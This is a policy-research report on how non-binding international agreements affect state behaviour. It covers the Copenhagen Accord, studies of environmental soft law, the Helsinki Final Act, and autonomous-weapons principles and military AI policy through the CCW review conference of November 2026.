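The timing of the three largest pledges suggests that the Accord did not prompt them. The European Union adopted its 20 percent target in 2007 and had passed the laws to enforce it by the spring of 2009. The United States and China announced theirs in late November 2009, about two weeks before the summit opened. It is quite possible that both governments settled on a figure because the summit was coming, but that would be an effect of the negotiations rather than of the Accord's text.

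The Accord also did not lead governments to promise more. The European Union had offered to cut emissions by 30 percent if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted that target. Individual countries' pledges did not change in Cancun either, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Cancun climate talks keeping options open to close the gap*.

Some targets required almost nothing. Russia promised to stay 15 to 25 percent below its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen further than that when the Soviet economy collapsed. Kuramochi and colleagues warn that a country on course for its target is not necessarily doing more than one that will miss. Whether a country meets its target can also depend on the accounting method. In December 2019 the Australian government expected to miss its target for the year 2020 but to stay within a total budget for 2013–2020, and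 the UN assessment counted this as success. *Pre-2020 climate commitment gaps of developed nations*, from the Indian research institute CEEW, ranks rich countries partly on such accounting problems.

The pledges were also too small in total. In 2010 UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report* estimated that global emissions in 2020 would be about 49 billion tonnes if every country met its pledge in full, roughly 5 billion too high for a chance of staying below 2 °C. Kuramochi and colleagues put the total for 2019 at 59 billion tonnes. A change in the land-use data accounts for about 2 billion of the difference. Much of the rest is consistent with governments choosing the easier end of conditional offers and with growth under intensity targets. The largest economies could therefore collectively beat their pledges even though global emissions far exceeded the estimate.

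*Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, by the economists Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro, provides the best evidence in the Accord's favour. It compared countries and found that signing Kyoto or the Accord led to significantly lower emissions than not signing, although several countries missed their targets. Moving factories abroad does not seem to explain rich signatories' lower emissions in the 2010s, because Kuramochi and colleagues report that rich countries' emissions fell at similar rates whether researchers counted what the countries produced or what they consumed.

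The selection effect is harder to dismiss, because governments that already had climate laws were more likely to offer demanding targets. The finding makes it plausible that Copenhagen had some influence, but it doesn't establish how much of the European decline, for example, came from Copenhagen and how much from laws Europe had already passed.

The pandemic had little lasting effect on emissions. Carbon Brief's *Current climate commitments are weak promises, not yet delivered* (2021) reports that global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels fell by 5.4 percent in 2020 and that UNEP projected a strong rebound the next year.

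### The hundred billion dollars

Rich countries missed the $100 billion climate finance goal in 2020 and met it two years late. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tracked the money since 2015 at the donors' request. It put the total at $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. By 2024 the total had reached $136.7 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

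Leaders did not divide the promised sum among donors, so no single government was responsible for the shortfall. They promised to "mobilise" the money, a term that covers private investment as well as aid, and private money made up $30.5 billion of the 2024 total. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* adds that loans dominated the public share and that low-income countries received only 7 percent of the total.

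The $100 billion climate finance goal probably influenced what states did more than most of the emissions pledges, though nobody knows what rich countries would have paid without it. Poorer countries could cite the figure at every later summit and check it against annual accounts. The delay in meeting it eroded trust in the talks, as *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (2024) noted. In Paris, governments made $100 billion the minimum for the next goal, which they set in 2024 at no less than $300 billion a year by 2035, as the OECD records.

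### Attempted decoy or origin of Paris?

On The Ecopolitics Podcast, Dimitrov described the Accord and the UN Forum on Forests as empty institutions. He had followed the Copenhagen talks from inside and saw the Accord as an attempt to disguise the summit's failure. Much of the record is consistent with his view. More than a hundred leaders had travelled to Copenhagen and needed something to announce. The text they left with had no legal force and was built around pledges that the largest emitters had already made public.

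However, the Accord did not end the demand for a treaty. Two years later, in Durban in December 2011, governments opened new talks on an agreement with legal force, to be finished by 2015, and those talks produced the Paris Agreement. Supporters of a forest convention, by contrast, were still waiting for one fifteen years after the Forum began.

The Belfer Center brief called the Accord "a rather artful compromise" that achieved about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected. Defenders of this view say that governments at Copenhagen replaced negotiated limits with national pledges, which allowed the United States and China to join the same system. Critics of the view can accept this history and still regret the change.

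The two sides partly address different questions. Dimitrov addresses what leaders wanted in December 2009, and the other side addresses what negotiators later did with the leaders' text. Leaders may have wanted cover for a failed summit, and officials could still have found the lists and reporting rules useful a year later. The two sides also measure the Accord against different alternatives. It was a retreat from a treaty of binding, negotiated targets, and governments have never returned to that kind of treaty for all the large emitters. But it may have been no weaker than what Washington and Beijing would have signed in 2009.

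The Paris Agreement kept the Accord's structure and its main weakness, pledges too small to meet the temperature goal. In the decision that adopted the Agreement, governments noted "with concern" that their new plans would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when staying below 2 °C required a level of 40 billion.

The Paris Agreement's binding procedures did change how a government leaves. The United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026, and had to give a year's notice each time. It never withdrew its Copenhagen pledge, but the Trump administration stopped pursuing it after 2017, and the pandemic then pushed US emissions below the target.

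## Comparisons across many agreements, surveys and experiments

Each case so far had unusual circumstances, such as an election, a war or a pandemic, which make it hard to generalise. Comparing many agreements at once can reduce this problem. But most of these comparisons cover non-binding texts that governments chose to write, which may do better than ones they settled for after a treaty failed.

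### Fourteen environmental case studies

In the 1990s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, studied how governments carry out environmental agreements. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects fourteen case studies from the project. Like Downs and colleagues, the researchers did not take compliance as proof that an agreement had changed what governments and firms did. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives whaling as an example. For most of their history the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance was nearly perfect.

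The researchers traced the history of each case and then estimated what governments would have done under a different kind of agreement. Raustiala accepts that the project's claims about non-binding commitments depend heavily on these estimates, and calls the evidence "suggestive".

The case histories supported the argument that governments promise more in a non-binding text, including goals they are unsure they can reach, because they worry less about being caught in breach. Victor (2016) called these "stretch" goals when he looked back on the project in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*. He read the research as clearly endorsing non-binding agreements, but only "under special circumstances".

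### The North Sea declarations

The best example is the North Sea. Two treaties from the 1970s already covered dumping and pollution from land, but the commissions that ran them moved slowly. From 1984 the environment ministers of the surrounding countries began to meet as well, and issued declarations that bound nobody. In London in 1987 they promised to cut the flow of nutrients and toxic substances into the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. (Nutrients from sewage and fertiliser feed algae, which use up the oxygen in the water when they rot.)

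According to Raustiala, these promises were far more ambitious than the binding rules. They were also easy to check because they were percentages, and ministers reviewed progress when they met again. Governments later turned some non-binding commitments into binding ones.

Most of the countries roughly halved their phosphorus, much of which came from sewage works and detergents, but fell well short on nitrogen, which comes mainly from farms. The promise also required more of some countries than others, because it covered nutrients only where they flowed into areas at risk of pollution. *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), an essay from the same project, records that Britain declared its North Sea coast had no such areas, while the Norwegian parliament put Norway's whole coast in that category.

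The effects of the declarations are also hard to separate from those of the laws around them. *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) treats the ministers' conferences, the 1992 treaty that replaced the two older ones and the European Union as partly overlapping institutions. The EU passed binding laws on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991, four years after the London declaration. The ministers who made the declaration also sat in the body that passed those laws, so it may well have helped, but some of the improvement in water quality came from the laws.

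### Air pollution and hazardous chemicals

A 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, required European governments only to freeze their emissions at the 1987 level. Twelve of them also made a non-binding pledge to cut emissions by 30 percent. Raustiala reports that the signatories probably cut more than they would have without the pledge. Norway is a doubtful case. It joined under pressure from its Nordic neighbours, according to the 1997 essay, and its emissions in the late 1990s were still close to their 1987 level.

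*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, a later statistical study, gives another reason for caution. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in countries subject to a rule with changes in countries that are not. The 1988 protocol appeared to have reduced emissions, but the reduction turned out to come from an enforceable EU directive that applied at the same time. The study calls the protocol "soft" because it lacked enforcement, although it was a binding treaty. The result concerns the freeze, not the 30 percent pledge, but six of the twelve countries that made the pledge were also subject to European law.

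The project's other main example was a voluntary scheme for trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Under "prior informed consent", a government could learn that other countries had banned or restricted a chemical and decide whether to allow imports of it, and exporting countries were supposed to respect the decision. The 1998 Rotterdam Convention made the scheme binding. The political scientist Hough traces the convention to an article in a voluntary code that the FAO issued in 1986, about twelve years before the treaty.

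It is much less clear whether the voluntary scheme kept dangerous chemicals out of countries that did not want them. The 1997 essay found too little data for a firm judgment and called this gap a major failing of the scheme. It said the negotiators of the binding version were about to make the same mistake.

### Why the voluntary promises were bolder

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, returned to the North Sea and acid rain eight years after the project's book and added a third case, the attempt to limit subsidies for fishing fleets. They confirmed that states agree to ambitious goals more easily in non-binding forums. But they gave less weight to the earlier explanation that governments feared breaching the law, and to the idea that non-binding texts avoid a vote in parliament. They thought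 the main advantage was that a non-binding text can leave out reluctant states and awkward industries.

If voluntary texts are bold because only willing states write them, then a text adopted by consensus in failed treaty talks loses that advantage. The 2006 declaration on anti-vehicle mines, which the objectors stayed out of, and the Forest Principles, which needed the objectors' consent, both fit this pattern.

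Skjærseth and colleagues also found that ambitious voluntary goals put pressure on slower states when binding talks followed, but only where the public cared about the problem and experts broadly agreed on the risks and remedies. They judged binding agreements better at changing what states do. Governments prepare these agreements more thoroughly, so they are more likely to carry them out, unless they have weakened the targets to get agreement. Part of the advantage comes from inspection and review, which states can also build into a non-binding text.

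With three cases, the study can show how these effects work but not how common they are. Two of the cases come from the earlier project, so the studies' similar findings are not independent confirmation.

### Three thousand American agreements

A larger sample is hard to assemble because nobody has kept a full list of non-binding agreements. The United States publishes its treaties, but its non-binding agreements are scattered among dozens of agencies. To collect them for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies and sued three departments. They built two databases with more than three thousand texts in total. One holds joint statements that governments issue after meetings. The other holds agreements that look like treaties, with numbered articles and sometimes procedures for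 settling disputes, but that the parties do not intend to be law.

As these texts became more common, presidents sent fewer treaties to the Senate, from about 23 a year under Clinton to about 12 under George W. Bush and about five under Obama. The number of binding agreements that don't need a two-thirds Senate vote also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

Bradley and colleagues explain the shift mainly by domestic procedure. A president could make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject without asking Congress, and until recently without telling it. When a congressional committee asked in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". In such cases no treaty talks had failed, because the governments expected a treaty to fail in the Senate and did not try for one.

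The databases show which agreements the United States makes but not whether anyone keeps them. Most of the treaty-like texts deal with technical cooperation between regulators, such as sharing information, which neither side has much reason to refuse. The collection also leaves out promises without a joint text, so the American pledge on anti-satellite tests would not count. Since September 2023 the government has had to report the more important non-binding agreements to Congress, but the law exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so military agreements will still be hard to study.

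### Space law and the stalled treaties

In space law, treaties mostly came first and non-binding texts followed, the reverse of the order that many accounts of soft law assume. Governments concluded five treaties between 1967 and 1979, but few joined the last, on the use of the moon. Since then they have mostly written non-binding texts, such as the space debris guidelines that the General Assembly endorsed in 2007 and the Artemis Accords of 2020, a set of principles for exploring the moon. The working group that collapsed in 2023 was thus trying to add to a field where states had already stopped making treaties.

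*An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) examines recent attempts to write global treaties in several fields. Kravik, who headed the treaty law section of Norway's foreign ministry, found that states still regularly ask for treaties but rarely get them, mainly because the great powers can no longer agree on new binding rules. For example, the Red Cross and the Swiss government consulted states for four years on a system to check compliance with the laws of war, but in December 2015 the states could not agree on one.

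He thought the law of the sea was an exception, partly because its negotiators had avoided forums that decide only by consensus. States adopted the BBNJ Agreement two years after his article, which fits that view. The UN convention against cybercrime fits his general pessimism less well, because the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 even though the United States and the European Union had opposed opening the talks.

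Kravik also gives the example of the articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The General Assembly has put off deciding whether to turn them into a treaty ever since, but courts and tribunals regularly cite them, often as a statement of customary international law. Judges could hardly use a list of banned weapons in the same way, because the articles mostly set out general rules that judges need to decide cases, and few governments have a strong interest in resisting them.

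### A record of failures

To find out how often talks fail, a researcher needs a list of attempts that includes the failed ones. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, made such a list for preferential trade agreements, which are treaties in which countries lower trade barriers for each other. She used press releases, leaked diplomatic cables and archived government web pages to list every such agreement that the United States or Canada tried to negotiate between 1980 and 2020.

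The list includes negotiations that governments had announced and that had held at least one formal round. A negotiation counted as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. Overall, 46 percent of the negotiations failed, including 42 percent of the American ones and 50 percent of the Canadian ones. The failed negotiations lasted at least 161 years combined. Failures became more common after the mid-2000s. Changes of leader made failure more likely. So did having more existing agreements, probably because an additional one mattered less.

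Her definition would classify some cases in this report oddly. The arms trade talks that collapsed in July 2012 would not count as a failure, because the delegates met again eight months later, but the talks on inspections for biological weapons would. A study of leftover drafts that used the 18-month rule would therefore exclude the draft that became law fastest. But a study that counted every session that ended badly would count the plastics talks at least twice.

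Konken did not record what the failed talks produced, and in many of them negotiators never finished a draft. They did finish the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed in 2016 but withdrew from before ratifying. The other eleven countries suspended about twenty provisions, many of which the Americans had wanted, and brought most of the text into force at the end of 2018. Because all eleven had already accepted the text, they only had to decide what to drop.

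Talks on trade between two countries are also easier to study than talks on a global ban, because either side can walk away, no country can block a deal between others, and the talks have a clear start. The 46 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often arms control talks fail, but it supports Dimitrov and colleagues' criticism of research that leaves out failed talks.

### Asking the people who use the texts

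Campaigners are among the main users of both treaties and declarations. For *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 243 professionals in campaign groups, 111 in environmental work and 132 in human rights, with an average of 12 years' experience. Recruitment began in the summer of 2013.

Each respondent considered a new, middle-income democracy whose courts were not yet fully independent. They used a slider from −50 to +50 to show how much influence campaigners would lose or gain if an international agreement did not exist. They did this for one binding and one non-binding agreement, in random order. Environmentalists judged the 1992 climate convention and the Rio Declaration, a statement of principles from the same summit. Human rights workers judged the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the 1948 Universal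 Declaration of Human Rights.

| | Environment | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Overall influence | Losing the treaty hurts nearly twice as much as losing the declaration | No clear difference |
| Taking governments to court | The treaty is more useful | The treaty is more useful |
| Other methods, such as public shaming | The treaty is more useful for nearly all of them | No clear difference |

The environmentalists put the loss of the Rio Declaration at about 10 points and the loss of the climate convention at about 19. Both groups thought international agreements helped them most in holding governments to account, especially in court, and least in training officials or building a country's capacity.

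The survey measured beliefs, which may be wrong, though the respondents use these beliefs to decide how to spend their organisations' money. Its larger weakness is that the agreements in each pair differed in more than legal form. The climate convention has a secretariat, regular reports and an annual conference, while the Rio Declaration has none of these. The Universal Declaration had also been around for 65 years, which gave it time to become well known. Some of the differences between the two groups were no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for age, income and other traits.

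Neither declaration came out of a failed treaty. The Forest Principles, which governments adopted at the same summit as the Rio Declaration, would have been a closer test. An experiment could test the question better still by showing all respondents the same text and varying only the account of its history. Some would read that states had chosen a declaration, and others that several states had blocked a treaty and accepted the declaration instead.

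### The Helsinki Final Act

The most famous case of campaigners using a non-binding text is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and on contact between people in East and West. The text contained both, and stated that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

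Soviet newspapers printed the Helsinki Final Act in full, as the governments had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report Soviet breaches of it, and similar groups followed elsewhere. Bradley and colleagues note that many people regard the Final Act as an important cause of the fall of the Soviet Union. Raustiala thought that non-binding agreements might work best among democracies, but the most celebrated one had half of its effect, if it had any, in dictatorships.

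The case for the Helsinki Final Act's influence has two weak points. First, the Act did not protect the people who relied on it. The Soviet government imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which had to disband in 1982. Real change came only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had many other reasons for reform. Second, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia also had binding human rights commitments. The Soviet Union had ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973. Charter 77, the best-known dissident manifesto in Czechoslovakia, begins with the two UN human rights covenants, which had just become law there, and cites the Final Act as confirming them.

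Helsinki added publicity and a series of follow-up meetings, in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases. Moscow kept attending because it valued the rest of the bargain. Failed talks seldom leave anything similar, because the parties never reached a bargain.

### Chosen texts and leftover texts

The studies differ in which texts they cover and in what they measure.

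| Study | Sample | Does it cover failed talks? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | 14 environmental cases | No, mainly agreements that states chose | Changes in conduct, judged from case histories |
| Skjærseth and colleagues | 3 environmental cases | No, mainly agreements that states chose | Ambition and changes in conduct |
| Bradley and colleagues | More than 3,000 American texts | No | How many there are, and of what kind |
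| Kravik | Recent attempts at global treaties | Yes | Why talks stall |
| Konken | American and Canadian trade talks, 1980–2020 | Yes | How often talks fail, and why |
| Hafner-Burton and colleagues | 243 campaigners | No | Beliefs about what is useful |

Kravik and Konken explain why talks failed but do not measure how the leftover texts affected states' conduct. The studies that do examine conduct look at texts that governments wanted. Raustiala stressed that non-binding agreements are "not merely 'failed treaties'".

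Evidence on non-binding agreements in general probably overstates the effect of texts left over from failed talks. Governments choose a declaration when they want to cooperate but dislike the delay or rigidity of a treaty. After failed talks, at least one government usually dislikes the content as well, and it is often the government whose conduct matters most, as with satellites and mines. The North Sea ministers also planned to meet again and review their progress, whereas there may be no later meeting where governments have to account for how they followed a chair's text. The Copenhagen Accord was an exception among leftover texts because reviews followed. Researchers also tend to study agreements that lasted long enough to attract attention.

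The bias could also run the other way, because many of the American agreements ask so little that they could hardly change anything, whereas a failed treaty draft may contain demanding rules in precise language. That precision may do little to change conduct, but later negotiators can copy the language, as they did with the Trans-Pacific Partnership. So the studies of chosen texts may overstate how much a leftover draft will change what states do, and understate how useful its wording will be if the states later change their minds.

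## Autonomous weapons: the 2019 guiding principles and what armies did

The talks on autonomous weapons are still running, but they have already produced texts that can be compared with what armed forces have done since. As most governments use the term, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried guns that can do this since the 1980s, to stop incoming missiles. The dispute concerns newer systems that could search a wide area for people or vehicles. In 2019 the members of the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on these weapons, and several armed forces have since written policies that look rather similar.

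### Why the experts wrote principles

In 2013 the CCW's members asked their chair to hold informal meetings "to discuss the questions" these weapons raise, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings, the 2016 review conference handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts that any member could join. The group's first task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

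In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Australia and South Korea were among those opposed, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have stopped it. The group could agree only on a list of "possible guiding principles". A year later it added one paragraph, as Article 36 (2019) points out, and the CCW's annual meeting adopted the list that November. The text, which SIPRI reprints, covers four subjects:

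- Law. International humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, applies fully to these weapons (a). States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances (e).
- Responsibility. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b). "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use is lawful (c), and the weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control (d).
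- Safety. States should consider hacking, acquisition by terrorists and the spread of the weapons (f), and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing (g).
- Policy. States should consider whether the technology could help armed forces obey the law (h). They should not describe the weapons as if they were people (i) or hamper peaceful uses of the technology (j). The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k).

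The 2019 principles ban nothing and set no limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, or for how long. Much of the list repeats duties that states already had. Principle (e), for instance, closely follows a legal review requirement that already applied to parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Principle (c), added in 2019, refers to "human-machine interaction". Most governments wanted the text to require human control over the use of force. The United States and Russia objected to references to human control as a critical issue, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a treaty. Everyone could accept "human-machine interaction", partly because almost any use of a machine involves some.

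Not everyone saw the principles as a defeat. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration in 2017 as a middle way, and in 2019 they presented the eleven principles as such a declaration, under their diplomatic initiative, the Alliance for Multilateralism. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition of groups that want a ban, replied that the principles were never "supposed to be an end in themselves".

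### Did opponents of a treaty use the principles against it?

In autumn 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee debated its first resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations record, a delegate, apparently Russia's, objected that the expert group was "the only and best forum" for the subject and that the principles had reaffirmed this. The wording of principle (k), "an appropriate framework", is weaker and leaves room for other forums.

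This case is weaker than the one against the UN Forum on Forests. Russia did not sponsor the principles, and the delegate used them to defend a forum, not to argue that they made a treaty unnecessary. The Assembly adopted the resolution despite the objection and has adopted another each year since.

### What states reported in 2020

The Latvian ambassador Janis Karklins, who chaired the expert group in the first half of 2020, invited governments to explain how they were putting the principles into effect at home. SIPRI counted 23 commentaries and papers involving 26 states parties, about a fifth of the CCW's membership at the time. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists documents by several governments, including Australia, China, Cuba, Finland, France and Germany. That September, Karklins's successor set out the common ground in a paper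 that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's documents.

In the commentaries, governments mostly explained how they understood each principle and which of their existing procedures they thought satisfied it, above all legal reviews of new weapons. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes the principles as a foundation for the group's later work that "can also guide States" in developing and using the technology. Article 36 (2020) thought the exercise useful because it pushed states toward more detailed positions. Such positions help negotiators, but they are not evidence that any army changed its rules. The commentaries were also voluntary, so the governments with least to report could choose not to submit one.

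### Where military policy came from

The United States had a policy on autonomous weapons seven years before the principles. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also provides for legal reviews, realistic testing and safeguards against enemy interference. Senior officials must approve some kinds of weapon before development and again before fielding.

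The United States probably had some influence on the Geneva principles. In 2018 the American delegation submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, and principle (h) covers much the same point. Principle (f), which covers hacking and false data, also has a counterpart in the 2012 directive, but this is weaker evidence of influence because engineers would worry about both risks anyway.

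The revision of January 2023 is a better test, because by then the Pentagon had the Geneva principles to draw on. It kept the phrase about human judgment and added a working group to advise on reviews. It also required AI in weapons to follow a list of ethical principles, but this was the Pentagon's own list, adopted in February 2020. The same subjects recur in the policies of American allies:

| Subject | Geneva, 2019 | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 | Japan, 2025 |
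|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing unintended bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can understand or trace how the system works | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists acquiring the weapon | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Not describing machines as people | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The subjects found only in the Geneva principles appear in none of the four later lists, while two that Geneva left out appear in all four. The Pentagon and NATO lists also share a phrase, "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", that appears nowhere in the eleven principles. The British and Japanese lists could also have drawn on civilian codes of AI ethics, which were common by 2019 and covered bias and transparency too.

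Britain's policy of June 2022 did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement could consist of setting the system's limits in advance. Under principle (c), states should likewise consider the operational context when deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. Britain may have taken this idea from the Geneva talks, but British diplomats helped write the principles, so they may have brought it to the talks themselves.

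The Netherlands began earlier, in 2015, when its official advisers recommended "meaningful human control". The government broadly accepted their advice the next year. In 2022 it supported banning weapons that escape human control altogether and regulating other autonomous weapons. The 2019 principles don't contain that two-part scheme, but the Red Cross had proposed a version of it in May 2021 and is a likelier source.

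The guiding principles are most likely to have influenced Japan, because its defence ministry had no detailed rules on AI in defence equipment until June 2025. The guidelines it issued then sort projects by risk and put the riskier ones through a legal and policy review, followed by a technical one. A project fails if it would produce a fully autonomous lethal weapon. But Japan had already told the expert group in early 2019, before the principles were final, that it had no intention of developing such weapons. The guidelines added a procedure for keeping that promise, and their technical checks are closer to the Pentagon's list than to the Geneva principles.

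The wording and timing of the principles suggest that they mostly recorded what the better-organised defence ministries already thought. No government is known to have cancelled a weapon because of them, and it is hard to name a weapon that they clearly rule out. They might have mattered more to governments that had no policy on autonomous weapons, but few of those governments have published one.

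### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two non-binding efforts began outside the CCW in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series started by the Dutch and South Korean governments. More than sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" there, and the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

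The Declaration covers all military AI, not only weapons. A revised version of November 2023 lists ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training, testing and safeguards. It also refers to the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's 2020 list. This wording clearly passed from American doctrine into an international text, not the other way round. The revision dropped one substantial promise in the February draft, that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

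Nearly sixty states had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia, China and India had not. Endorsement required almost no change from the United States, whose forces were already under orders to do what the Declaration promised. Any effect would be on partners such as Japan that were writing their first rules. The case for such an effect is stronger for the Declaration than for the Geneva principles, because its endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare practice. The Geneva principles got that kind of follow-up only once, in 2020.

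Support for the REAIM texts has since fallen. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" that restored the language on nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text of twenty principles. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals don't.

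The two countries with the largest military AI programmes endorsed the vaguest text and declined the most recent one. The American position changed after a change of government, not after the addition of a clause that Washington could not accept. The twenty principles covered human responsibility, chains of command, testing and training, much as the American declaration of 2023 had.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

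Under President Trump, the United States also changed its position at the United Nations. It had voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the 2025 resolution.

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave the Pentagon 180 days to make its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The AI company Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in late February the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI then signed a contract that bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. The published terms cite the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

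That clause limits the Pentagon only as far as the Pentagon's own policy does. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has long said need not mean that a person approves each target. Officials can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress or other governments, just as the British Air Ministry widened its bombing orders in 1940.

### On the battlefield

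Battlefield needs have shaped what armies do. Ukraine, which signed the text at A Coruña, uses drones that lock onto a target and fly the last stretch themselves, because Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Russia has similar weapons. Campaigners told the Associated Press that some forces had already used armed drones that strike independently, though only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

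Most of the harm so far comes from drones that a person still flies or directs. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. A rule on autonomy would not cover most of those strikes. It would matter for future weapons, because jamming gives every army at war a strong reason to remove the link to a human operator.

### From principles to a rolling text

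Meanwhile, the expert group could not agree on a report for the December 2021 review conference, and the chair issued a summary on his own responsibility, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records. The conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, the same campaign under its shorter name, called the new mandate "shockingly short" of what was needed.

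In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group a more definite task, to write "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The group's new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a rolling text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It opens with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

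The rolling text went further than the eleven principles. Versions from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Because it read more like a treaty, supporters could unite behind it. According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, more than 40 states were willing to start negotiations from it when the experts met in March 2026, and more than 70 by the end of that week, after a group of African states joined. By August, the supporters included 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

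The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Treaty supporters thought that reaching consensus had made the text much weaker. Turkey joined the consensus only on its own stated understanding of the elements, according to another United Nations transcript.

### The review conference of November 2026

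Russia had been disrupting the CCW's meetings for some time. In November 2024 it would accept the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the members had to meet informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The members avoided a repeat in 2025 by skipping the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reports. A dispute over observers' rights held up the first day of the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

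Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States suggested five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Most of what followed took place in private. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors.

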